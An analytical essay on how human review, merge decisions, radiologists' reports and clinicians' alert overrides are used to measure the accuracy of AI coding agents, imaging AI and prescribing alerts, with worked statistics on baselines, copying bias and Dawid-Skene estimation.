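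METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

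METR mixed the AI patches with 47 that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. These are known-good cases, the counterpart of Anthropic's dangerous commands, so how often reviewers reject them shows their false-rejection rate. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Without this baseline, METR would have attributed every rejection to the AI models, including those caused by the maintainers' strictness or the artificial setting.

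METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its corrected score is 50%. That score equals the share of the model's patches that are good, assuming maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones.

On average, the models' automated test scores were 24 percentage points higher than the corrected scores from maintainers, and 35 points higher than the uncorrected ones. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the correction raises to about 33%. The size of the correction greatly affects the result and depends on several assumptions.

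#### Bad patches that maintainers accept

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let *g* be the share of patches that are good and *b* the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate is then 0.68*g* + *b*(1 − *g*), which gives:

g = (acceptance rate − b) / (0.68 − b)

If the acceptance rate is 34% and maintainers accept no bad patches (*b* = 0), the formula gives METR's 50%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the result falls to 0.24 / 0.58, or about 41%.

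METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected, so maintainers could wrongly accept only bad patches that had passed. This limits how much such mistakes can inflate the score. Suppose 70% of a model's patches pass, including all the good ones, and maintainers accept a tenth of the bad patches that pass. Accounting for those mistakes lowers the corrected score from 50% to 47%.

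Nobody knows the true value of *b*. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed them. METR treats that case as a test error, but it could be the maintainer's error. Either way, the review is weak evidence about *b*, because METR didn't choose the patches at random and a patch that fails its tests is probably easier to recognise as bad than one that passes.

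Anthropic's study measured detection but not false rejection, and METR's did the reverse. A study could measure both by planting known good and known bad cases among the same reviewers' work. For the bad cases, METR could have included patches that projects merged and later withdrew because they caused bugs, although some maintainers might remember them.

#### How good the known-good patches were

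The correction also assumes that all 47 human patches deserved acceptance. A project may have merged a mediocre patch years ago, or its standards may have risen since. If half of the maintainers' rejections were justified, then 84% of the human patches were good, and maintainers accepted 81% of the good ones. Dividing 34% by 81% gives a corrected score of 42% instead of 50%.

The 68% may also be too high. The human patches were already part of the projects' code, and METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised them. If maintainers accepted some for that reason, the baseline understates how often they reject good patches, and the correction to the models' results should be larger.

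The 68% baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. A model with 34% accepted could therefore have a corrected score from 43% to 63%, before counting any uncertainty in the 34%. METR states that its error margins don't include the baseline's uncertainty.

The corrected gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each in the study, so pytest's large gap could come from the project's standards or from one strict maintainer.

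#### What counts as a wrong patch

Maintainers sometimes rejected working patches because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Maintainers who have to work with the code for years would count these patches as errors, but someone who only wants to know whether a patch fixes a bug would not.

METR checked whether fussiness about details explained the gap by having each patch rated on how close it was to being acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small complaints are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

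METR cautions that the study doesn't compare AI and people under equal conditions, because each model had one attempt at each issue, while human contributors normally revise their patches after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The models seemed to be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but METR considers that evidence weak. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

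### Merge rates in real projects

Outside experiments, maintainers decide on agents' pull requests every day, and researchers have counted the results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 by the same agents, in popular projects written in the programming language Python. These are the shares that the projects merged:

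| Agent | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% |
| All five | 71% | 77% |

Copilot ranks last in one column and third in the other, so the ranking depends on which projects and months a researcher picks. Codex ranks first in both, but that may partly reflect how people use it. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a developer starts a task in Codex and reviews the result before opening a pull request, while Copilot's agent works on an issue that a developer assigns to it. Codex users can therefore discard a bad result before it becomes a pull request and gets counted.

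Merged code may not have been reviewed by anyone. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and that only 15.9% showed any human participation. In the sample for *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merges came within six minutes of the pull request. Some developers had surely looked at the code beforehand, but others may have accepted it without looking.

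*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of the projects that received agents' pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review, but only 13% did in February 2026. If more review leads to more rejections, merge rates could fall even as the agents improve.

#### Why projects reject pull requests

Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents. In 35.7% they found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass its tests. Another 31.2% had a different cause, such as someone else having already solved the problem. For the remaining 33.1%, they couldn't find a reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 67.9% of rejections in a different sample came without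 clear feedback.

Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample. Agents' failures led to the rejection of between about 13% of all the pull requests, if none of the unexplained rejections were the agent's fault, and about 25%, if all of them were. Using the rejection rate as the error rate would therefore count rejections that had other causes as agent errors.

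That still leaves out errors in merged pull requests. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 of these and found that reviewers had helped with 15.4%, either by giving feedback that the agent acted on or by changing the code themselves. They had helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 but only one of Codex's 167. The merge rate counts a patch as a complete success even if a maintainer had to repair it.

#### Agents that work in lenient projects

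Comparing agents' merge rates with people's can mislead if the two contribute to different projects. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied about 349,000 pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. Some developers submitted work done with an agent under their own names, so only the code's history showed traces of the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests and 78.9% of those without any sign of an agent. Within the same project, however, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged.

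Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even if their rate is lower in every project. In an invented example, a lenient project merges 95% of people's pull requests and 91% of agents', while a strict project merges 70% and 66%. Agents do worse by 4 percentage points in each. But if 90% of the agents' pull requests go to the lenient project and only 35% of people's do, the overall rates are 88.5% for agents and about 79% for people.

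Projects were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge a pull request openly labeled as an agent's than one from a person, even for the same type of change in the same project. Maintainers may be biased against work with an AI label, or developers may check an agent's work less before submitting it. The merge rate doesn't show which of these explains the gap.

### Fixes and reverts after the merge

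If reviewers let bad code through, a later fix or revert (restoring the old version) may reveal the errors. Researchers have used fixes and reverts for outcome monitoring, with conflicting results.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that for 22.9% of agents' pull requests, a later fix touched at least one of the same files within 30 days of the merge. Such a fix may be unrelated to the agent's work, so two people labelled a sample of these cases, and an AI model that largely agreed with them labelled the rest. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a fix that corrected the agent's own change.

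Over the period when the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. This is fairly good evidence that agents' code needed fixes more often, but not necessarily that it had more errors. In 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code, the agent that wrote the code also made the fix. A developer who can ask an agent to repair a small flaw in minutes may fix flaws that a busy person would leave alone.

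In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months, through May 2026. Overall, developers changed or deleted agents' lines about as often as people's. But they corrected agents' lines 49% more often (confidence interval 5% to 112%), and bug fixes accounted for most of the difference. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

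Reverts were 42% more frequent for agents' lines of code, but the interval runs from 43% less frequent to more than three and a half times as frequent. So even a study this large doesn't show whether projects revert agents' code more often.

Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more rework, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share merged without review was associated with about 6% more rework of agents' code relative to people's. We would expect this if reviewers catch real errors, but projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

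Other researchers found no disadvantage for agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's, or less likely, to introduce bugs. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that developers didn't change agents' lines any sooner than people's in the same projects. When each pull request counted equally, developers changed agents' lines later than people's.

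#### How the choice of measure changes the result

Rahman and colleagues use an invented example to explain why it matters to count each pull request equally. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. Another 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever changes. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by analysing one set of code in 88 ways. The analyses differed, for example, in how they followed a line through later edits and whether they compared code within projects or across them. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference from human code but not its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the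 result depended on them. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

The team also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data. It confirmed that developers change agents' and people's code at similar rates overall, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how later changes were classified as corrections. Simple keyword rules, such as searching for "fix", agreed poorly with human judgement, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

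All of these studies can count only errors that somebody noticed and corrected. A bug that would soon draw complaints in a popular feature may remain for years in a part of the program that nobody uses. As with refused loans, nobody learns how many rejected pull requests would have worked.

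## Radiology: comparing AI findings with radiologists' reports

Radiologists write a report on each scan that states what they found, whereas a maintainer can reject an agent's patch without writing a better one. A hospital that uses AI to look for broken bones can therefore compare the AI's finding with the radiologist's report on the same scan and count how often they disagree. If the radiologist saw the AI's finding first, a disagreement is an override.

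The simplest measure is the concordance rate, the share of scans on which the AI and the report agree. It can make an AI seem more accurate than it is when the condition is rare. If 5% of head scans show a bleed, software that never flags one agrees with 95% of accurate reports. Hospitals therefore also calculate sensitivity, the share of scans with the condition that the AI flags, and specificity, the share of scans without it that the AI does not flag. For both, they usually assume the report is correct.

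### What hospitals do

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe between April and June 2024. The most common monitoring method was to compare the AI's results on old scans with the radiologists' reports by hand. Most who described this had done it while trying out a product, before regular use. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring any AI at the time, because many of their projects were still at that early stage. The researchers had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may well monitor less. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents didn't compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'.

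Interviewees most often blamed a lack of time and money. One had done the work unpaid. Several said colleagues didn't consistently record the AI's errors, even when they only had to click a button to agree or disagree. Another complained that people click more often when the AI is wrong than when it correctly finds nothing, which makes the clicks as unrepresentative as a chatbot's thumbs-down ratings.

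Software that reads radiologists' reports could compare them with the AI's findings automatically, and one radiologist in the US used such software. Others were wary because radiologists word their reports differently and sometimes ambiguously. If the software misreads a report, the hospital will record an error that the AI never made, or miss one that it did.

### Two studies with opposite results

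When the AI and a radiologist disagree, which of them is usually right? Two recent studies give very different answers.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined 650 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital's AI marks lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. Its findings fully matched the radiologist's report on only 104 scans (16%). An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the other 546 and sided with the original report in all but two.

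In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% with senior trainees and 67% with junior trainees.

Goh and colleagues don't say which session these figures come from, but the figures match the radiologists' reported accuracy only in the session with AI. If they come from that session, the disagreements were overrides, and most of them were mistaken. The same figures imply that the AI alone would have been right on about 85% of the mammograms, slightly more than the 84% consultants achieved with its help.

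| | Lung nodules | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| What had to match | Presence, number, size and location of nodules | Cancer or no cancer |
| Radiologists | 18 chest specialists | 4 consultants and 13 trainees |
| Cases | 650 consecutive scans | 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer |
| Source of the right answer | One radiologist, who saw the report and the AI's output | Biopsy or two years of follow-up |
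| Disagreements | 84% of scans | 16–19% of readings |
| AI right when they disagreed | At most 2 of 546 | 55–67% |

The lung AI's test was much harder because the AI could find the right nodule and still differ from the report on its size. The main difference was about detecting an "actionable" nodule, one that could affect the patient's care, in only 180 scans (28%). Even that number may be too high, because one example of a missed actionable nodule is 2 mm wide, although the study's definition generally starts at 6 mm.

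The radiologists also differed. Specialists wrote all the lung reports, while most of the readers in Singapore were trainees, and none of them had read mammograms with AI before.

The studies also differed in how they established the right answer. A biopsy's result doesn't depend on what the radiologist or the AI thought. Later outcomes are less useful for conditions that doctors treat at once, since the treatment can change the outcome. The lung study relied on one adjudicator, who could see which opinion came from a colleague and which from the software, and who may have given the colleague the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the source of each opinion would have reduced this risk.

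The mix of patients matters at least as much. In Singapore, the AI was right in most of its disagreements with consultants over women with cancer (157 of 223), because it caught cancers that they missed. The consultants were right in most of the disagreements over women without cancer (79 of 96), because the AI raised false alarms. Half of the women in the study had cancer, but in a screening programme very few do. If 5 in every 1,000 women had cancer, and the AI and the consultants performed as they did in the study, the AI would be right in only about 18% of their disagreements, instead of 55%.

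### Reports that miss what the AI finds

If a hospital treats the radiologist's report as the truth, it counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such disagreements are not the AI's mistake. For three months, an AI looked for broken ribs on chest X-rays from the emergency department of a hospital in Taiwan, and the researchers hid its findings from the radiologists.

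The AI flagged 1,788 cases. The reports mentioned a fracture in 431 of them, so by that standard only 24% of its flags were right. From the flagged cases with no fracture in the report, the researchers picked 11 in which the patient had also had a CT scan, which shows fractures more reliably. In 7 of the 11, the scan confirmed a fracture that the report did not mention.

If the same proportion of all 1,357 disputed flags were real fractures, 72% of the AI's flags would have been right instead of 24%. The 72% figure is probably too high, because doctors tend to order CT scans for people with worse injuries, and the researchers also chose cases for their clinical interest. CT scans of a random sample of the disputed cases would have given a usable estimate, but they would have exposed some patients to radiation only for research.

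### Reports influenced by the AI

Huang and colleagues at least used reports that the AI had not influenced. In normal use, radiologists often see the AI's findings before writing their reports, which are then no longer an independent check.

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how AI influenced radiologists' answers in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*. Seven radiologists looked for fractures on 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with AI. When they changed their answer for an image, they switched to the AI's answer 74.6% of the time.

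Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, a radiologist is right on 950, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 140 scans, with the AI wrong on 95 and the radiologist wrong on 45. The concordance rate would be 86%, which is lower than the AI's true accuracy of 90% because the 45 scans that only the radiologist got wrong also count against the AI.

Now suppose the radiologist starts looking at the AI's answer first and adopts it in 90 of the 140 disputed cases. This corrects 45 mistakes and introduces 45 new ones, so the radiologist is still right on 950 scans. The AI is still right on 900, but the two now agree on 95%. A hospital that used concordance to measure the AI's accuracy would have underestimated it by 4 percentage points before the change and overestimated it by 5 afterward.

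*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared a fracture-detection AI with radiologists' reports at a Budapest hospital, before and after the radiologists could consult it. Disagreements fell from 15.6% to 12.6%, perhaps partly because radiologists copied the AI's findings. But the two periods had different patients, and an expert's review found that the AI also did better in the second period. Nobody recorded which radiologists had looked at the AI's output, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from copying.

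Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists could see the AI's results, which might have made the two agree more often. They argue that with so little agreement, many of the radiologists probably didn't rely on the AI. That seems right for most of the reports, but the radiologists could still have relied on it for the 104 scans on which the two agreed.

Hiding the AI's output from radiologists would solve the measurement problem, but it could harm patients. In the study of children with brittle bones, the radiologists' average accuracy per image rose from 85% to 92% with the AI's help, even though the AI alone was only 82% accurate. As a compromise, a hospital could ask radiologists to record their opinion on a random sample of scans before they see the AI's answer. They could still change their opinion afterwards, and the hospital would have an independent reading to compare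 with the AI's.

### Errors that nobody disputes

An adjudicator who sees only the disagreements misses any error that the AI and the radiologist share. In the example, this hardly matters while the radiologist works independently, because reviewing the 140 disagreements will reveal 95 of the AI's 100 errors.

Copying makes the blind spot ten times as large. Only 50 disagreements remain, and the AI is wrong in all of them. The adjudicator finds 50 of the AI's errors and misses the other 50, so the hospital concludes that the AI is wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%. The adjudicator also sides with the radiologist in every disagreement, even though the radiologist has copied 45 of the AI's errors. So when an adjudicator almost always backs the report, as in the lung study, that doesn't prove that radiologists are catching the AI's errors.

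After the copying starts, the AI and the radiologist agree on 950 scans, and both are wrong on 50 of those. Checking a random sample of 200 of the 950 would reveal about 10 errors, enough to show that something was wrong.

Gurabi and colleagues had an expert determine the right answer for the whole set of X-rays, and they describe a small wrist fracture that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. Their counts imply that both missed only 5 of 621 fractures in the first period and none of 567 in the second. These numbers are surprisingly low, since independent misses would have produced about 8 and 4, and the actual numbers should be even higher because some fractures are hard for anyone to see. One possible reason is that the expert also rechecked the disagreements to refine the answer key, so these cases may have received more scrutiny than the rest.

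### Estimating accuracy without the right answer

Sometimes no biopsy or trusted expert is available, but several people have read each scan. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reader's accuracy from the readers' answers alone. It works because accurate readers tend to agree with each other, while a poor reader's mistakes rarely match anyone else's.

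Their method starts with a guess at the right answer for each case, such as the majority's opinion. It treats the guesses as correct and calculates how often each reader makes each kind of error. It then uses these error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is in every case, giving more weight to the more reliable readers. It recalculates the error rates from these improved guesses, and repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

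The simplest version needs only a little algebra. Suppose an AI and two radiologists each answer yes or no. They make their mistakes independently, and each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the patient has the disease. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *b* the first radiologist's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

It helps to measure how much better than guessing each reader is. Let u = 2a − 1 for the AI, so that *u* is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfection, and define *v* and *w* in the same way for the first and second radiologists. The equation then becomes:

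2 × agreement − 1 = uv

Suppose the AI agrees with the first radiologist on 86% of scans and with the second on 78%, and the two radiologists agree with each other on 81.5%. This gives three equations:

uv = 0.72, uw = 0.56, vw = 0.63

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the AI's score:

u² = (0.72 × 0.56) / 0.63 = 0.64

So *u* is 0.8, and the AI's accuracy is 90%. The radiologists' accuracies are 95% and 85%. We can calculate these without knowing the right answer for any scan, but we have to assume that the readers do better than guessing. Otherwise, *u* could also be −0.8, which would make the AI right 10% of the time.

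#### What copying does to the estimate

The AI and the first radiologist are the pair from the earlier example. When that radiologist adopts the AI's answer in 90 cases, 45 for better and 45 for worse, their agreement rises from 86% to 95%. The other two agreement rates stay the same. Now *uv* is 0.90, and the calculation gives:

u² = (0.90 × 0.56) / 0.63 = 0.80

The AI's estimated accuracy rises to 94.7%, although it is still right on only 90% of scans. The method has mistaken copying for skill.

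An attentive statistician would notice the error in this case, because the first radiologist's estimated accuracy is 100.3%, which is impossible. But the error doesn't always produce an impossible estimate. If the radiologist instead defers in a random 90 of the 140 disputed cases, their actual accuracy falls to about 92% and their agreement with the second radiologist to about 79%. The estimates are then 96% for the AI and 98% for the first radiologist, both of which are plausible but wrong.

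Three readers give three agreement rates, which are all needed to estimate the three unknown accuracies, so none are left to test the assumption that the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader would help, because four readers give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies. Even then, readers who all struggle with the same faint fractures will agree on the wrong answer, and the method will overrate them.

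The assumption that errors are equally likely in both groups is also unrealistic for radiology. Without AI, the consultants in Singapore correctly cleared 96% of the women without cancer but caught only 68.5% of the cancers. Dawid and Skene's full method allows for this by giving each reader two error rates, one for each group. With three readers and a yes-or-no question, there are seven unknowns: six error rates and the share of patients who have the disease. The readers' answers can form eight patterns, but because the frequencies must add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent. Those seven are just enough to estimate the unknowns, which again leaves no data to check the estimate.

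### A national registry of disagreements

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the US professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI that automatically compares AI results with radiologists' reports. Hospitals send it the AI's results, the text of the reports, details of the scans and patients' demographics. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry uses a language model to identify what each report found, such as whether there was a bleed in the brain, and compares that with the AI's result. ACR calls the language model's output a "surrogate ground truth" because it is inferred and no radiologist checked it.

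ACR (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry covers, including strokes, collapsed lungs and broken necks. Stjepanovic (2025) explains in *Assess-AI Report User Guide* that each hospital can compare its concordance rate with the national rate for the same product. If disagreements increase, staff can trace the individual cases and look for a cause. The registry started in 2024, and take-up was slow at first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join.

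The registry removes much of the manual work that Chow and colleagues' interviewees complained about, and it should be good for detecting sudden changes, such as the AI performing worse on images from a new scanner. It is less suited to measuring accuracy. ACR's list of required data doesn't include whether the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report. A hospital where radiologists accept the AI's results without question could therefore score above the national rate, while one where they catch its mistakes could score below. Reviewing only the disagreements also misses errors that the AI and the radiologist both made.

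Language models can misread reports too. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine models to read the reports on 29,766 head scans and check an AI that looks for bleeds. The best two scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital would still need people to check a sample of the reports. ACR says it tests its prompts and monitors the models' performance.

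### What US regulators have done

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical AI before sale, mostly based on tests with old data. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could find registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance in real use, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what makes them investigate further. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request didn't propose any change of policy.

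In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which again asked for views on monitoring after release. In September it awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test a "jury" of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million exams, according to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*. Such a jury faces the same difficulty as Dawid and Skene's readers, because language models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that a report is right.

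The FDA has also hired ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in a talk in November and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also questioned how much a nominal human review of an AI-read X-ray protects patients. According to the article, a hospital needs to decide what the reviewer should check and how to audit whether the check works.

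## Hospital alerts: ignored warnings and outcomes changed by treatment

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a model trained on data, but researchers have studied overrides of them since at least 2000. Unlike a radiologist's report, which gives a second opinion to compare with the AI's, an override usually leaves only a click and perhaps a reason picked from a menu.

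Doctors override most of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that doctors and other prescribers at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

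The Alabama doctors' 98.9% override rate would mean that nearly all of the allergy alerts were useless if the doctors were always right, but it isn't evidence of the alerts' quality if they clicked without reading.

### Checking overrides against patients' charts

To separate these explanations, researchers have asked experts to judge from patients' charts whether each override was appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A researcher collected the relevant facts about each override, a physician judged it, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. In the review by Poly and colleagues, the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 29.4%, for this study, to 100%.

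Even among drug-interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95% across studies. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the teams' criteria. The share also depends on which doctors are studied. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, but all 496 came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

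Most of these studies examined only overrides, so they measured the share of overrides that are correct. That can be high even if doctors ignore most of the good alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, also examined alerts that doctors seemed to have accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged whether each was relevant to the patient:

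| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alerts | 340 | 14 | 354 |

If irrelevant alerts count as wrong outputs, the doctors' detection rate was 96% (340 of 354) and their false-rejection rate was 54% (15 of 28). They overrode 92.9% of all alerts, almost the same as the 92.7% that were irrelevant, but only because the 15 relevant alerts they overrode nearly offset the 14 irrelevant ones they didn't. About 96% of the overrides were correct, even though the doctors overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

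The study's override rate also depends heavily on what counts as an override. The computer log listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as accepted, but many doctors had deleted the order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which reclassified at least 155 of the 182 accepted alerts as overridden. Under the log's original classification, 7.0% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the accepted ones were relevant, so the logged decisions contained almost no information about which alerts were relevant.

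These numbers don't describe the whole alert system, because the team chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. With only 28 relevant alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-rejection rate runs from about 36% to 70%. The three reviewers often disagreed before they discussed a case.

Alerts are hard to judge partly because a warning can be medically correct but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes how pharmacists at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, assessed 647 alerts in two steps. They first judged 535 (83%) to be medically correct, then judged only 105 (16%) to be relevant to the patient. For example, the blood-pressure drugs candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists considered that warning irrelevant for a patient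 whose potassium was normal. The software's error rate was therefore 17% when judged on medical correctness and 84% when judged on relevance to the patient.

Overrides also can't reveal dangers for which no alert appeared. The Erlangen pharmacists made 244 interventions to improve patients' medication, and the software had prompted only 86 of them. (The hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check, partly to avoid swamping the doctors.)

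### Why the stated reasons are weak evidence

Many systems ask doctors why they are overriding an alert. In Alabama, the most common answer was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%, followed by "Chart Review: No action", at 29%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that false alerts are so frequent that they expect them and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Doctors answered that the allergy information was incorrect only 0.4% of the time, although most of the alerts were for drugs the patient had already taken.

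Sincere override reasons can also mislead, because many of them don't dispute the alert. In the Saudi hospital, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27%. If they meant it, they agreed with the alert in three out of five overrides, though a promise to monitor doesn't prove that anyone did. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also prescribe two drugs despite a warning about heart rhythm and then order an ECG because of it. The warning was useful in that case, but the log records it as overridden.

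This also weakens some of the expert reviews. According to Poly and colleagues, reviewers typically checked whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable, then looked for support in the chart and guidelines.

### Finding faulty alerts

Overrides are more useful for finding individual alerts that need attention than for measuring accuracy. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. They left out drug-interaction and allergy alerts. They ranked the rest by number of overrides, plotted each alert's count over time and looked for points where it at least doubled or halved. They then showed the results to a panel of more than 30 experts.

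Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. One asked staff to verify a newly admitted patient's medication list, and staff took no action on 299,523 of the 303,166 times it appeared. The panel blamed the alert's design, because it appeared if a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Other alerts in the group existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply remove them.

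Overrides had risen sharply for three of the eleven alerts. One of these warned that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with other staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking at about that time. The override rate would not have identified the three rising alerts, because it averaged 95.3% for them and 95.0% for the eight stable ones. The jump in the number of overrides helped the team decide where to look, but people still had to find out whether the alert or the staff was at fault.

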